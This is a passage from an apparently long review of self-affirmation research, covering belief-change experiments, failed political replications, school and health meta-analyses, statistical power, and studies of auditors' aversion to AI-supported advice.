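Steele's theory predicts that a mathematician or doctor who feels threatened by a machine's success will judge the evidence more fairly after reflecting on something else she values. The most influential tests of this idea were about political views rather than machines. Researchers recruited students with strong views on capital punishment, abortion or American foreign policy and gave them evidence or arguments against those views.

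### Capital punishment and abortion

*When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) reports three experiments. The first had 72 students, of whom 47 strongly supported capital punishment and 25 strongly opposed it. The experimenter told them the study was about memory. One group affirmed themselves by writing about a trait they valued, and the other listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours.

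All the students then read a four-page scientific report that contradicted their view. The researchers had made it up and attributed it to two Yale academics. Supporters read that murder rates had risen in 12 of 14 states after they adopted the death penalty, and opponents read that the rates had fallen. The two versions described identical methods.

The researchers combined seven ratings into a score for how favourably each student responded. The ratings included how reasonable the report's authors seemed, how well the death penalty deters murder, and the student's own attitude to the penalty. The score averaged 0.18 among students who had affirmed a valued trait and −0.23 among the others, a gap of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation (F(1, 63) = 7.10, p = 0.01). The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of a difference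 at least this large if affirmation had no effect.

Affirmation did not significantly change how far the students' overall attitudes moved. On a 13-point scale, affirmed students moved 1.74 points towards the report's conclusion and the others moved 1.56 (F < 1). Someone who opposes executions on moral grounds can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them, so this result does not necessarily mean that the affirmed students were still being defensive. The researchers suspected that the writing exercise was too weak to change such a central attitude, so they tried a stronger affirmation.

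In the second experiment, 80 Stanford students took a test of how well they could read people from photographs. The experimenter told one group, the affirmed students, that they had scored in the top 5% and interviewed them about their talent. The other group had to wait for their results. After reading the same reports on capital punishment, the affirmed students moved 1.93 points on a seven-point scale and the others moved 1.25 (F(1, 72) = 4.12, p < 0.05). About 62% of the affirmed students moved at least two points, compared with 40% of the others. Affirmed students also found the report more convincing (4.70 against 4.13 out of 7), but this difference was not quite statistically significant (F(1, 72) = 3.79, p = 0.055) and seemed to occur only among the women.

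The students who received praise may have wanted to please the experimenter, who then handed them the report. They gave their answers confidentially in a sealed envelope, which makes this less likely.

The third experiment is harder to explain as politeness. Sixty-four students with strong views on abortion read a debate between a pro-choice and a pro-life advocate. They then wrote either about the value they had ranked first out of 11 (the affirmation) or about why the value they had ranked ninth might matter to a typical Stanford student. Students who were not affirmed rated the advocate on their own side 1.74 points higher than the opposing one on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.00 point higher among affirmed students (F(1, 55) = 4.85, p < 0.035).

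The gap narrowed mainly because affirmed students rated their own side's advocate lower than the other students did (5.76 versus 6.17; F(1, 55) = 4.04, p < 0.05). They rated the opposing advocate higher (4.76 versus 4.43), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Students generally said the debate had made them more confident in their views, though affirmed students reported a smaller increase. They averaged 5.53 on a scale where 5 meant no change, and the others averaged 6.35 (F(1, 50) = 5.49, p < 0.025).

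Affirmation did not raise students' ratings of both advocates, which it should have done if it had simply made them more agreeable. It also had no significant effect on their mood. The effect on bias seems to have come mainly from pro-choice students, although the paper's averages for them contradict its description and are probably transposed.

In all three experiments, every participant read a challenge to a strongly held view. With no unthreatened group for comparison, the results cannot show that affirmation helps only people under threat. That interaction effect would be the best support for an identity explanation.

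### When people had their political identity in mind

Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, came closer to testing for that interaction. They kept the evidence the same and varied how much the situation drew attention to people's political identity. In a pilot study, students, only some of whom considered themselves patriots, read a report that partly blamed American foreign policy for the conditions that led to the 11 September 2001 attacks. The experimenter wore an American flag pin for some students, while for others she wore a white lab coat and described the study as one about rational judgment.

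Patriots thought less of the report than the other students did in three of the four conditions. The difference disappeared only among students who had both seen the flag pin and affirmed a personal value. The interaction between patriotism, affirmation and the experimenter's clothing was statistically significant (t(69) = 2.10, p = 0.04).

A flag pin may hint at the experimenter's own politics, so the next study used questionnaires instead. The 43 participants, all patriots, agreed with statements about either standing up for their values or being rational, then read the report on foreign policy. Two further studies concerned negotiation. In one, 35 pro-choice students bargained over an abortion bill with a woman secretly working for the researchers. Some of the students first wrote down what they truly believed the bill should contain. In the other, 39 pro-choice students each wrote an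 opening offer for an imaginary negotiation, after reading either that good negotiators stand up for their beliefs or that they make reasonable compromises.

| What students had in mind | Measure | After affirmation | After recalling a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up for their values | Openness to the report (1 to 9) | 6.40 | 5.22 |
| Being rational | Openness to the report (1 to 9) | 5.70 | 5.96 |
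| Their true beliefs on abortion | Concessions made | 7.43 | 3.94 |
| No reminder of their beliefs | Concessions made | 4.45 | 5.56 |
| Standing up for their beliefs | Restrictions accepted | 10.23 | 8.05 |
| Making compromises | Restrictions accepted | 7.91 | 11.11 |

In each study, affirmed students were more open or flexible than the comparison group when they had their convictions in mind. Only the pilot and the first study measured how people judged evidence. The others involved negotiation, and a negotiator can make concessions without changing her mind.

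In the first study, affirmation also made a bigger difference to students who considered being American central to their self-worth. Among students one standard deviation above average on this measure, openness was 6.48 after affirmation and 5.35 after recalling a failure. Among those one standard deviation below average, the figures were 5.57 and 5.86. This supports an identity explanation, because the report should have threatened the first group more.

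The role of the questionnaires is less clear. When the researchers tried them on 21 other students, the one about values did not measurably strengthen students' sense of conviction, which was already high. The one about rationality made them see themselves as more rational. Thinking about rationality may therefore have removed the effect of affirmation, even if thinking about values did nothing to create it. Cohen and colleagues accept something close to this, suggesting that partisans normally have their identity in mind when they read a challenge to their views. That would explain why the experiments in 2000 worked without a reminder. If so, affirmation might do little for a radiologist who reads a study at work, where she already expects herself to be rational.

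### A comparison group that had recalled a failure

Students in the 2007 studies who did not affirm themselves wrote about failing to live up to an important value, or about hurting someone or letting them down. No group wrote about something neutral. The 1.18-point gap in openness (6.40 versus 5.22) could therefore mean that affirmation made people more open, that recalling a failure made them less open, or both.

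The published results don't show how much affirmation raised scores and how much recalling a failure lowered them. If students who wrote about something neutral would have scored 6.30, affirmation added only 0.10 points and recalling a failure took away 1.08. If they would have scored 5.30, affirmation added 1.10 points and recalling a failure took away 0.08.

In the first case, the study would still support the idea that threatening people's self-worth makes them resist evidence. But it would give a hospital little reason to try affirmation, because its radiologists would not otherwise write about their failures. The 2000 experiments avoided this problem, because listing meals or writing about an unimportant value is unlikely to threaten anyone.

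### How affirmation might work

Affirmation may work by giving people a broader view of themselves. Critcher and Dunning (2015), in *Self-affirmations provide a broader perspective on self-threat*, argue that a threat dominates the working self-concept, the parts of the self a person has in mind at the time. Affirmation brings other parts back to mind, so the threat seems narrower. In their research, affirmed participants felt less completely defined by the threatened part of themselves but considered it just as important.

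The 2007 study of patriots fits this explanation. Among students who had their values in mind, those who were affirmed rated the problems of the Middle East as more important than the comparison group did (7.22 against 5.87), so affirmation did not make them care less about the issue. Affirmation had no detectable effect on how carefully students said they had read the report or on how many thoughts they listed about it.

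Crocker, Niiya and Mischkowski (2008), in *Why Does Writing About Important Values Reduce Defensiveness?*, point instead to positive feelings towards other people. Someone who has just written about her friends may be readier to give a report's author the benefit of the doubt. If so, the fact that affirmation reduces a response would be weaker evidence that the response was protecting self-worth. But this explanation does not easily fit the second experiment in 2000, in which students heard that they had done well on a test. The explanations may also be compatible. Sherman and Hartson (2011) propose a model with several stages, in which affirmation both strengthens people's psychological resources and changes how they see the threat.

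The effect of affirmation also seems to depend on timing. *When self-affirmations reduce defensiveness* (Critcher, Dunning and Armor, 2010) found in four experiments that affirmation reduced defensiveness if it came before threatening feedback. If it came afterwards, it worked only when people had not yet reached a defensive conclusion. Students in the abortion experiment affirmed themselves after reading the debate but before rating the advocates, so many may not yet have made up their minds. Affirmation would probably come too late for a radiologist who has already told her colleagues that a study is worthless.

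Critcher and his co-authors also suggest that people may become defensive only when a researcher's questions prompt them to. Someone who reads an article about AI and moves on might never form a defensive opinion of it. If so, experiments that ask for an opinion would make people seem more defensive than they usually are.

Affirmation also works less well when people know what it is for. In *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (2009), Sherman, Cohen and colleagues found weaker effects when they told participants that the exercise was meant to raise self-esteem, or that it might influence how they judged the information that followed. This is some evidence that participants were not just trying to give researchers the results they wanted, because knowing the purpose should have made that easier. It also makes affirmation awkward to use openly, since a hospital that told its staff the exercise would make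 them more receptive to AI might cancel the benefit.

### When affirmation made people less open or less careful

Affirmation can also make people less flexible. In the last of the 2007 studies, students who had read that good negotiators compromise accepted an average of 7.91 restrictions on abortion after affirming themselves, compared with 11.11 after recalling a failure (t(33) = 2.74, p = 0.01). Cohen and colleagues had predicted this because, in their view, affirmation frees people from whichever identity the situation brings to mind, in this case that of a cooperative negotiator. But the students in the comparison group had just written about hurting someone or letting them down, and guilt may have made them unusually accommodating. The study had no neutral group, so it is unclear which exercise caused the difference.

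Affirmation may also make people pay less attention to the quality of arguments. In *The Effect of Self-Affirmation in Nonthreatening Persuasion Domains*, Briñol, Petty and colleagues (2007) tested this with a nonthreatening advertisement for a mobile phone. In the first experiment, 111 students in Madrid wrote about either their most or their least important values. They then read either strong arguments for the phone (for example, it was waterproof and used little power) or weak ones (for example, it had a clock and a two-digit password).

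People who read carefully should like the phone much more after strong arguments than after weak ones. Briñol and colleagues found that affirmation before the advertisement made people process it less carefully. They attribute this to confidence, since people who feel sure of themselves see less need to examine new information. Affirmation after the advertisement instead made people rely more on the thoughts they had already had about it.

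These results concern a topic on which people had nothing to defend. They suggest that affirming everyone could do harm, because a reader who feels no threat from AI might become more confident and read a study less closely.

### Small samples and flexible analyses

The experiments were very small by present standards. The main studies in both papers divided students into four groups, with an average of 16 to 20 students per group in the 2000 experiments and 9 to 11 in the 2007 studies. If affirmation raises openness by half a standard deviation when people have their identity in mind, and has no effect otherwise, a study with four equal groups would need about 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that interaction.

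Small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance in a small sample. In the face-to-face negotiation, affirmed students who had stated their true beliefs made 3.49 more concessions than the comparison group, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations after statistical adjustment. A brief writing exercise is unlikely to have an effect that large.

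The pilot and all three main studies in the 2007 paper found the predicted interaction. Even if each had a 60% chance of finding it, all four would do so only about 13% of the time. The researchers may have been lucky, or less successful studies or analyses may have gone unreported, as often happened in psychology at the time.

Neither paper reports preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. Few psychologists preregistered studies then, but it would have helped here because the researchers had many choices. After affirmation failed to change attitudes in the first capital punishment experiment, they made attitude change the main outcome of the second. In the last of the 2007 studies, the difference among students who had read about standing up for their beliefs had a p-value of 0.10. The researchers defended a one-tailed test, which considers only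 differences in the predicted direction and so halved the p-value to 0.05. They gave reasons for both decisions, but a reader cannot tell whether they would have made the same choices if the results had been different.

Researchers have also added many conditions to the theory. Affirmation is supposed to work when people have the relevant identity in mind, have not yet reached a defensive conclusion and do not know the purpose of the exercise. Some evidence supports each condition, but together they make it easy to explain away the later null results.

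### Whether the persuaded students were more accurate

People who are easier to persuade are not necessarily better judges of evidence. The two reports on capital punishment used the same invented methods to reach opposite conclusions, so affirmation moved supporters and opponents towards claims that could not both be true. It was reasonable for the students to change their minds to some degree, since the evidence seemed strong and they had no way of knowing that the reports were fake. But the researchers did not work out how large the change should have been, so in the second experiment the unaffirmed students' shift of 1.25 points may have been too small, or the affirmed students' shift of 1.93 too large.

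The abortion debate offers a slightly better standard, because students who judged two equally good advocates fairly would rate them equally. The researchers gave both advocates the most persuasive arguments they could find, but a student may still honestly think the best arguments for her own side are better than the best arguments against it.

A stronger test would vary the quality of the evidence. Suppose unaffirmed radiologists rate a sound study of a scan-reading program 4 out of 7 and a badly flawed one 3 out of 7. If affirmed radiologists rate the same studies 5 and 4, affirmation has made them more generous but no better at telling the two apart. If they rate the studies 5 and 3, it has made them more discerning.

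Joshua Correll and two colleagues tested self-affirmation in 2004 using a debate about raising tuition fees, in which each speaker made strong, moderate and weak arguments. According to Cohen and colleagues, affirmation made students less biased in judging the arguments only if the issue was important to them. Briñol and colleagues add that affirmation, if anything, made students who cared little about the issue less sensitive to the quality of the arguments, although that trend was not statistically significant. The same exercise might help a radiologist judge a study of scan-reading programs, but it might make a reader with no stake in the result less likely to notice the study's flaws.

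## Attempts to repeat self-affirmation effects in politics, schools and health

Researchers have now tested self-affirmation in politics, education and health on far more people than the early experiments included. The political studies are the closest match to a doctor facing unwelcome evidence about a machine, and a set of 11 political experiments found essentially no benefit. In schools and health, the average effects are small and positive, but results vary widely and publication bias may have inflated the averages.

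### Eleven political experiments

*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) reports 11 experiments by eight teams that had hoped affirmation would reduce political bias. In March 2018, Lyons asked other researchers for finished but unpublished studies, whatever the results. The paper includes every study they offered.

The experiments had between 130 and 3,799 participants each, and about 8,300 in total. In each, some participants did an affirmation exercise and others did a neutral task. In five experiments, without reading anything new, they then answered questions on topics such as conspiracy theories that suited their party or their feelings towards the other party. In the other six, they also received information. For instance, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler showed people graphs of insurgent attacks in Iraq, the number of American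 jobs or global temperatures, and asked them about the trend.

Affirmation had no overall effect. That alone would not count against Steele's theory, which predicts a benefit only for people with something to defend, because averaging over everyone would dilute that benefit. Lyons and colleagues therefore focused on whether the effect of affirmation depended on what people had at stake, usually measured by their party or how strongly they supported it.

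In one of the experiments, participants rated the credibility of a message calling climate change a hoax. Suppose Republicans rate it 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1 and everyone else rates it 0.40, a gap of 0.30. If affirmation lowers the Republicans' rating to 0.60 and doesn't change the others', the gap shrinks to 0.20, so the interaction is −0.10. If affirmation lowers everyone's rating by 0.10, the interaction is zero, because people with nothing to defend change as much as the Republicans do.

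Across all 11 experiments, the pooled interaction was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.006. On a seven-point scale, even the ends of that interval are less than a tenth of a point from zero. The teams estimated 23 interactions, and only one was clearly different from zero, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

The precision of the pooled figure is a little misleading, because most of it comes from the two largest experiments, in which nobody read any new evidence. The six experiments that gave people information are closer to the case of a doctor reading a study. The average of their 11 estimates, weighted by precision, is close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 either way. The true margin is somewhat wider, because several estimates come from the same people. A small effect is still possible, but not one as large as in the 2007 study of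 patriots, where the corresponding interaction was about 0.18 on the same scale.

Lyons and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. These were conceptual replications, so no team repeated an earlier experiment exactly, and the teams may have applied the exercise badly. Some samples were small. Hardly any experiments varied how threatened people felt. The teams assumed that political questions are threatening enough to a strong partisan, which is plausible but hard to confirm. A request for unpublished studies is also likely to bring in failures, because researchers usually publish striking successes.

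Lyons and colleagues list 13 earlier political studies that had encouraged the teams behind the new experiments. Their median size was 115 participants, and all 13 together had fewer people than the largest new experiment. Most found that affirmation worked only in combination with another factor, which varied from study to study. In 2015, Binning and colleagues published three experiments on approval of President Obama. Each result depended on a different combination, and the p-values were 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting its effect would produce a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 only about 3% of the time, so three in a row is a warning sign.

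### Why an interaction needs so many people

Researchers need a much larger sample to show that affirmation helps only threatened people than to show that it helps threatened people. This is because the first claim requires testing an interaction, which is a difference between two differences, and each of those comes from only half of the participants.

Suppose N people split evenly into two groups, and we measure everything in standard deviations. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is then 2 ÷ √N for the difference between the groups. With four equal groups (threatened or not, affirmed or not), the standard error of the interaction is 4 ÷ √N, twice as large. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error, so to detect an effect of size d it needs

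N = (2.8 × 2 ÷ d)² for a simple difference

N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ d)² for an interaction

Doubling the standard error therefore quadruples the required sample. The figures in the table are rounded. The last column assumes that affirmation helps unthreatened people half as much as threatened people, which halves the interaction.

| Benefit to threatened people (standard deviations) | Sample to detect it, testing only threatened people | Sample to detect the interaction, if others gain nothing | Sample to detect the interaction, if others gain half as much |
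|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 130 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.30 | 350 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| 0.17 | 1,100 | 4,300 | 17,400 |

Only four of the 11 political experiments had more than 500 participants, and none of the experiments from 2000 and 2007 had more than 80. An experiment also needs more participants to detect the interaction when few of them are threatened. If one in five is threatened, it needs over 50% more participants than if half are.

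Researchers can save money by testing only people under threat, but then they cannot tell reduced defensiveness from general goodwill. They can also split a modest sample into subgroups, at the risk of unstable results. The undergraduate experiment in *Re-Examining the Link Between Grandiose Narcissism, Self-Esteem and the Processing of Negative Status-Related Information* had enough participants for its main comparison, but the researchers warned of this risk for its subgroups. Their one promising interaction relied on a personality scale with low internal consistency.

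### A classroom exercise that worked in some schools

The largest trials of self-affirmation took place in schools. They measured grades, which can improve without a pupil accepting any unwelcome claim, so they reveal little directly about how people judge evidence. But they used the same kind of writing exercise, based on the same theory, and independent teams have repeated the procedure closely.

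Self-affirmation theory connects to grades through stereotype threat, the risk of confirming a negative stereotype about the abilities of one's own group. Black and Hispanic students in the United States may worry about this in class, and the stress may lower their performance. In 2006 Geoffrey Cohen and three colleagues asked seventh graders at a racially mixed school to write briefly about values that mattered to them. Black and Hispanic students' grades rose, closing as much as 40% of the gap between them and their white and Asian classmates. By a later calculation, these students gained about 0.75 standard deviations, a large effect for a few minutes of writing.

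*Context Moderates Affirmation Effects on the Ethnic Achievement Gap* (Protzko and Aronson, 2016) reports a test of the original self-affirmation materials with ninth graders at two schools in New York State. One was an inner-city school where 94% of students were Black or Hispanic, and the other was in a wealthier suburb, where 26% were. The exercise had no detectable effect on either group. At the end of the semester, Black and Hispanic students who had affirmed their values averaged 1.99 on a four-point grade scale, compared with 2.05 for those who had not. White and Asian students averaged 3.32 with the exercise and 3.26 without it.

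The study had ample power to detect a benefit of 0.75, so it is good evidence against one that large but much weaker evidence against a small one. Many families never returned the consent forms, so the analysis probably included only about 150 Black and Hispanic students. A sample of that size has about a 15% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations.

Protzko and Aronson suspect that the racial mix of the schools made the difference, because roughly half of the students in the earlier successes were Black or Hispanic. Their own study included no school with that mix, and the exercise failed equally in both of the schools they tested. They acknowledge that students should feel most threatened where they are outnumbered, as in the suburban school, so affirmation should have helped them most there. Another possible reason is that local rules kept the researchers from presenting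 the exercise as ordinary classwork. Students were told that outside researchers wanted to know about their values, whereas in 2006 the exercise had seemed to come from the teacher. Protzko and Aronson also mention that the original result may have been partly luck.

A better test of whether luck explained the results came from a school district that ran the exercise in two successive years. *Threat in Context* reports that in the first year the exercise narrowed the racial gap in grades by 12.5% in schools where Black and Hispanic students faced a high level of threat, and had no effect in the others. Hanselman and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects*, repeated the exercise with the next year's students, using the same procedures. They found no benefit, and could rule out one larger than 0.10 standard deviations. They also tested the conditions that theorists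 had proposed, and none could account for the difference between the two years.

The students from the successful year did keep their advantage. Borman, Grigg and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Affirmation Effects Are Produced by School Context*, followed 920 students into high school and found that the exercise had cut the growth of the racial gap by 50%. This figure applies only to the growth. If, for example, the gap would have widened from 0.8 to 1.0 grade points without the exercise but widened only to 0.9 with it, the growth would be halved and the gap would be 10% smaller. The benefit was again greatest in schools where minority students had more reason to feel threatened, and it depended on how seriously students took the writing.

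Random assignment makes this good evidence that the exercise had a real and lasting effect on that group of students. But the follow-up covers only the year with good results, and a head teacher deciding whether to adopt the exercise should consider both years.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of values affirmation on academic achievement* (Wu, Spreckelsen and Cohen, 2021) combined 58 studies, including work by Cohen, who had led the original experiment. Affirmation raised the achievement of students under identity threat by 0.15 standard deviations and that of other students by 0.01. The larger gain would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. It is a fifth of the gain in the original experiment, but would still be worth having for so little effort.

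These two averages are the best evidence that affirmation helps only people under threat, but publication bias could produce the same pattern. Researchers may be less likely to publish a study if threatened students did not improve, and that decision doesn't depend much on how the unthreatened students did. If the unpublished studies are mostly ones in which threatened students gained nothing, the average for threatened students is too high and the average for unthreatened students is about right.

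### Health messages and missing studies

Health research is more relevant to how people respond to evidence, because many experiments ask participants whether they accept a warning about something they do. A smoker who reads that smoking causes cancer is in a similar position to a radiologist who reads that a program outperforms her. Both can protect themselves by finding fault with the research.

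Epton and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change*, combined 144 tests:

| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Average per test | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 101 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 87 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 59 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

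The effect on acceptance of the message, the outcome that matters here, is 0.17, about a quarter of the effect on students' responses to the capital punishment report in the first experiment from 2000. Its interval nearly reaches zero, and a typical test with 101 people had about a 14% chance of detecting an effect that small.

Behaviour changed more than acceptance or intentions did, which is odd if affirmation works by making people more open to the warning. In that case, the effect should weaken from belief to intention to action. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages*, a smaller meta-analysis of 16 studies, found similar effects on intentions (0.26) and behaviour (0.27), but studies with a larger effect on intentions did not tend to have a larger one on behaviour. Affirmation may change behaviour in some other way, for example by giving people more self-control.

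Unpublished studies could also explain why the average effect in the table is larger for behaviour than for the other two outcomes. The tests of behaviour had the smallest samples, and with 59 people the two groups have to differ by about 0.52 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the average will be most inflated where the samples are smallest.

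According to Epton's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the review team searched databases and asked researchers for unpublished work to limit publication bias, then kept 41 of 894 papers. Such requests rarely uncover every unpublished study. If the team missed another 17 tests of message acceptance with an average effect of zero, including them would reduce the estimate from 0.17 to about 0.11.

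Statisticians can try to correct for studies missing from the literature. *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine* describes the most popular method, trim and fill. In an unbiased literature, the results of small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If small studies with poor results seem to be missing, the method adds invented mirror images of the ones with good results and recalculates the average. This assumes that the imbalance comes from publication bias, but small studies may find larger effects for other reasons, such as researchers supervising each participant more carefully. Tests for publication bias also often lack the power to detect it, so finding none is not very reassuring. Lyons and colleagues point to signs of publication bias in another branch of affirmation research, on stereotype threat.

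Affirmation also failed in at least one group of people with a strong stake in their views, which the average does not show. Reavis and colleagues (2017) gave an affirmation exercise to parents with negative views of vaccines. The exercise did not make them more willing to vaccinate their children, and may have made them less willing.

### Prejudice and well-being

In a registered report, a journal or review panel assesses the study's plan before the researchers collect any data, so a disappointing result cannot prevent publication and the researchers cannot quietly change the analysis. Alnajjar, Badea and Sternberg used this format in *Self-Affirmation and Prejudice Against Religious Groups*, with a representative sample of 602 French people. In one of Badea's earlier experiments, affirmation had reduced support for discriminatory measures after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, but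 in another it had increased prejudice against Muslim immigrants among Christians.

In a study by Alnajjar and colleagues, participants wrote about secularism, humour or neither, then rated their feelings towards Muslims and Christians and divided resources between groups. The researchers treated secularism as related to the threat because it is an important public value in France and is closely tied to arguments about Islam. They treated humour as unrelated. Under Steele's theory, people should affirm a value unrelated to the threat, and the researchers predicted that writing about humour would reduce prejudice the most. The study had an 88% chance of detecting a difference of about six points on a 100-point scale.

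People who wrote about secularism reported warmer feelings than either of the other groups, while humour did not have the predicted effect. The researchers found no evidence for their prediction that the effect of writing about secularism would depend on whether people understood it as the freedom to practise any religion or as a ban on religion in public institutions. The result casts some doubt on the standard advice to choose a value unrelated to the threat. However, the study measured prejudice rather than judgments about evidence, and writing about secularism may have reminded people that it protects believers too.

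The evidence that affirmation makes people feel better has grown. *The impact of self-affirmation interventions on well-being* (2025) combined 129 tests from 67 articles. Affirmation improved how people saw themselves by 0.32 standard deviations, general well-being by 0.29 and social well-being by 0.26, and it reduced psychological barriers by 0.22. The benefits lasted beyond the day of the exercise.

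Well-being studies test whether affirmation restores a sense of worth, but not whether that sense of worth leads to fairer judgment, so their results are not evidence that it does. The radiologist could finish the exercise in a better mood, more satisfied with her life and just as sure that the study of the program is worthless, and she might even feel less pressure to reconsider.

If self-worth only weakly affects openness to evidence, self-affirmation will do little to change people's judgment. Suppose that when people's self-perception improves by one standard deviation, they become 0.2 standard deviations more open to unwelcome evidence. (The 0.2 is invented.) An exercise that improves self-perception by 0.32 standard deviations would then raise openness by about 0.06 (0.32 × 0.2). An experiment would need over 7,000 threatened people to detect that effect, and four times as many to show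 that nobody else benefits.

### Whether the right conditions can explain the failures

Defenders of affirmation reply that it was never supposed to work everywhere. Rebecca Ferrer and Geoffrey Cohen make this case most fully in *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019). They argue that affirmation leads to change only if people face a threat at the time and have the resources to act on it soon afterwards. A smoker who affirms herself just before reading a warning, and who can join a programme to help her stop, should benefit more than one who is not worried or has no such help. In their analysis of health studies, effects on behaviour were larger in studies with a timely threat or timely resources, and larger still in studies with both.

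The school results partly agree. Wu and colleagues found larger effects where threatened students were underperforming more, where schools had more money, where the researchers waited longer to measure achievement, and where the exercise looked like normal classwork. The last finding is consistent with Protzko and Aronson's failure to replicate the effect, since their exercise did not look like classwork.

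However, both meta-analyses compared studies that differed in many ways at once. Well-funded schools, for example, may also have had better teachers or more careful research teams. Someone who already knows which studies succeeded can usually find something they have in common. If affirmation needs five conditions and a typical study has an 80% chance of meeting each one, only about a third of studies will meet all five. A defender of affirmation could then dismiss two thirds of failures without looking at how well they were done.

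Anyone who dismisses the 11 failed political experiments because nobody made sure that participants felt threatened must also dismiss most of the studies that had seemed to support affirmation in politics. According to Lyons and colleagues, none of the earlier political studies manipulated threat to identity either, and only the 2007 experiments varied how much people had their identity in mind.

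The second year in the school district is the closest to a fair test of the reply that self-affirmation works only under certain conditions. The schools, procedures and kinds of students were the same as in the first year, and the conditions that should have mattered had already been written down. Those conditions did not explain why the exercise had stopped working. This does not refute the general idea, since the two years may have differed in some way that nobody measured. But a condition that nobody can name in advance can't be used to predict when the exercise will work or to decide whether a school should try it.

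The average effect also helps determine whether unknown conditions are a plausible explanation. Lyons and colleagues cite an analysis of direct replications in psychology, which found that effects averaging zero seldom vary much between settings, while larger ones often do. By that standard, the search for the right conditions is worth continuing in schools, where threatened students gain something on average, but is less promising in politics, where the average effect is zero.

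Some of the conditions for affirmation to work are also hard to apply to judging evidence. Stopping smoking takes time, help and perhaps money, so it is reasonable that affirmation works better where people have them. Reading a study fairly takes little more than the study and the training to understand it, and a radiologist has both. If affirmation does not make her fairer, a defender of affirmation would have to argue that she felt no threat or that the exercise came at the wrong time, and researchers can control both the threat and the timing in an experiment.

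More worryingly, John Kotcher, who ran one of the political experiments, suggested that affirmation may set off helpful and harmful processes at once, making its overall effect hard to predict. There is some evidence of harm. Lyons and colleagues note that in a 2013 study by van Prooijen and colleagues, affirmation made people with green views more environmentally minded and people with opposing views less so. In *Self-Affirmation and Productivity*, Rockenbach and colleagues (2023) describe a field experiment with a poor and stigmatised group in Namibia, in which recalling past successes made people less productive. They suspect that some participants struggled to think of any successes, which would turn the affirmation into a reminder of failure. However, Kotcher's suggestion is compatible with any result unless researchers measure the two processes separately.

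Some economists have begun to vary the conditions of self-affirmation deliberately instead of looking afterwards for those that mattered. Schneiders and Tonke (2025), in *One Size Fits All?*, registered a plan to randomly assign people to one of 16 versions of the exercise or to a comparison task, and to test whether the effect varies with gender, social status, age and ethnicity. The versions differ in whether the writing is private, whether people write about values or experiences, whether they describe one or several, and whether they know the purpose. The experiment measures how much work people do in a paid task, so it can show which version affects this most, but not whether any version makes people judge unwelcome evidence more fairly.

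An experiment on how people judge evidence could vary the threat in the same way. Before running it, researchers could publish a list of the people and circumstances for which they expect affirmation to make no difference. If affirmation affects openness about as much as health researchers found it affects message acceptance, the experiment would need about 4,300 participants.

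## Self-affirmation tried against resistance to AI and robots

Self-affirmation made no detectable difference in the political experiments, but it might reduce resistance to machines, because a program that can do an accountant's work challenges the accountant's competence more directly than a graph of job numbers challenges a partisan. Researchers have tried it with auditors, other employees and consumers. The auditor experiments are the most relevant because they measured how people judged advice. Auditors who had affirmed their skills gave more weight to advice that relied heavily on AI.

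### Auditors and a specialist who relied on AI

Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The accounts often include estimates, such as the value of a business that nobody has recently sold. Managers can estimate this value by forecasting the business's earnings and reducing them by a discount rate, a yearly percentage that accounts for delay and risk. A business that earns $10 million a year indefinitely is worth $125 million at 8% (10 ÷ 0.08), but only $100 million at 10%. Managers who want the company to look richer have a reason to propose a low rate, so auditors often ask a valuation specialist whether it is reasonable.

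*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that gave highly experienced auditors a case of this kind. The auditors first ranked their professional skills. They tended to put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about the importance of their strongest skills, and others about the importance of their weakest. The researchers call the second task disaffirmation, because it draws attention to skills that auditors lack and their firms increasingly want.

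All the auditors then assessed a discount rate proposed by a client's managers. The rate was aggressive, and in every version of the case a specialist with the same qualifications said so. The versions differed only in how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. For example, if managers proposed 8%, the specialist advised 10% and an auditor settled on 8.5%, she would have given the advice a weight of 0.25.

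According to Moone (2026), in *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, the researchers recruited the auditors through several major firms in the Netherlands. They visited offices and training events, where participants worked with pen and paper, which reduced distractions. As far as the auditors knew, the writing task had nothing to do with the audit case. This was a sensible precaution because affirmation works less well when people know its purpose.

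Sebastian Stirnkorb, one of the researchers, told Moone that the effects were strong and consistent. However, neither Moone's article nor the researchers' own gives the number of auditors, the average weight they gave the advice, their average ratings of the specialist or the size of any difference. The direction of the results is clear, but readers cannot judge their size or precision from these articles.

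### What each comparison found

Among auditors who had written about their weakest skills, those whose specialist relied heavily on AI gave the advice less weight than those whose specialist relied less on AI. They also rated the specialist less competent and the advice lower in quality. The advice was identical, so the description of how the specialist had reached it must have caused these differences.

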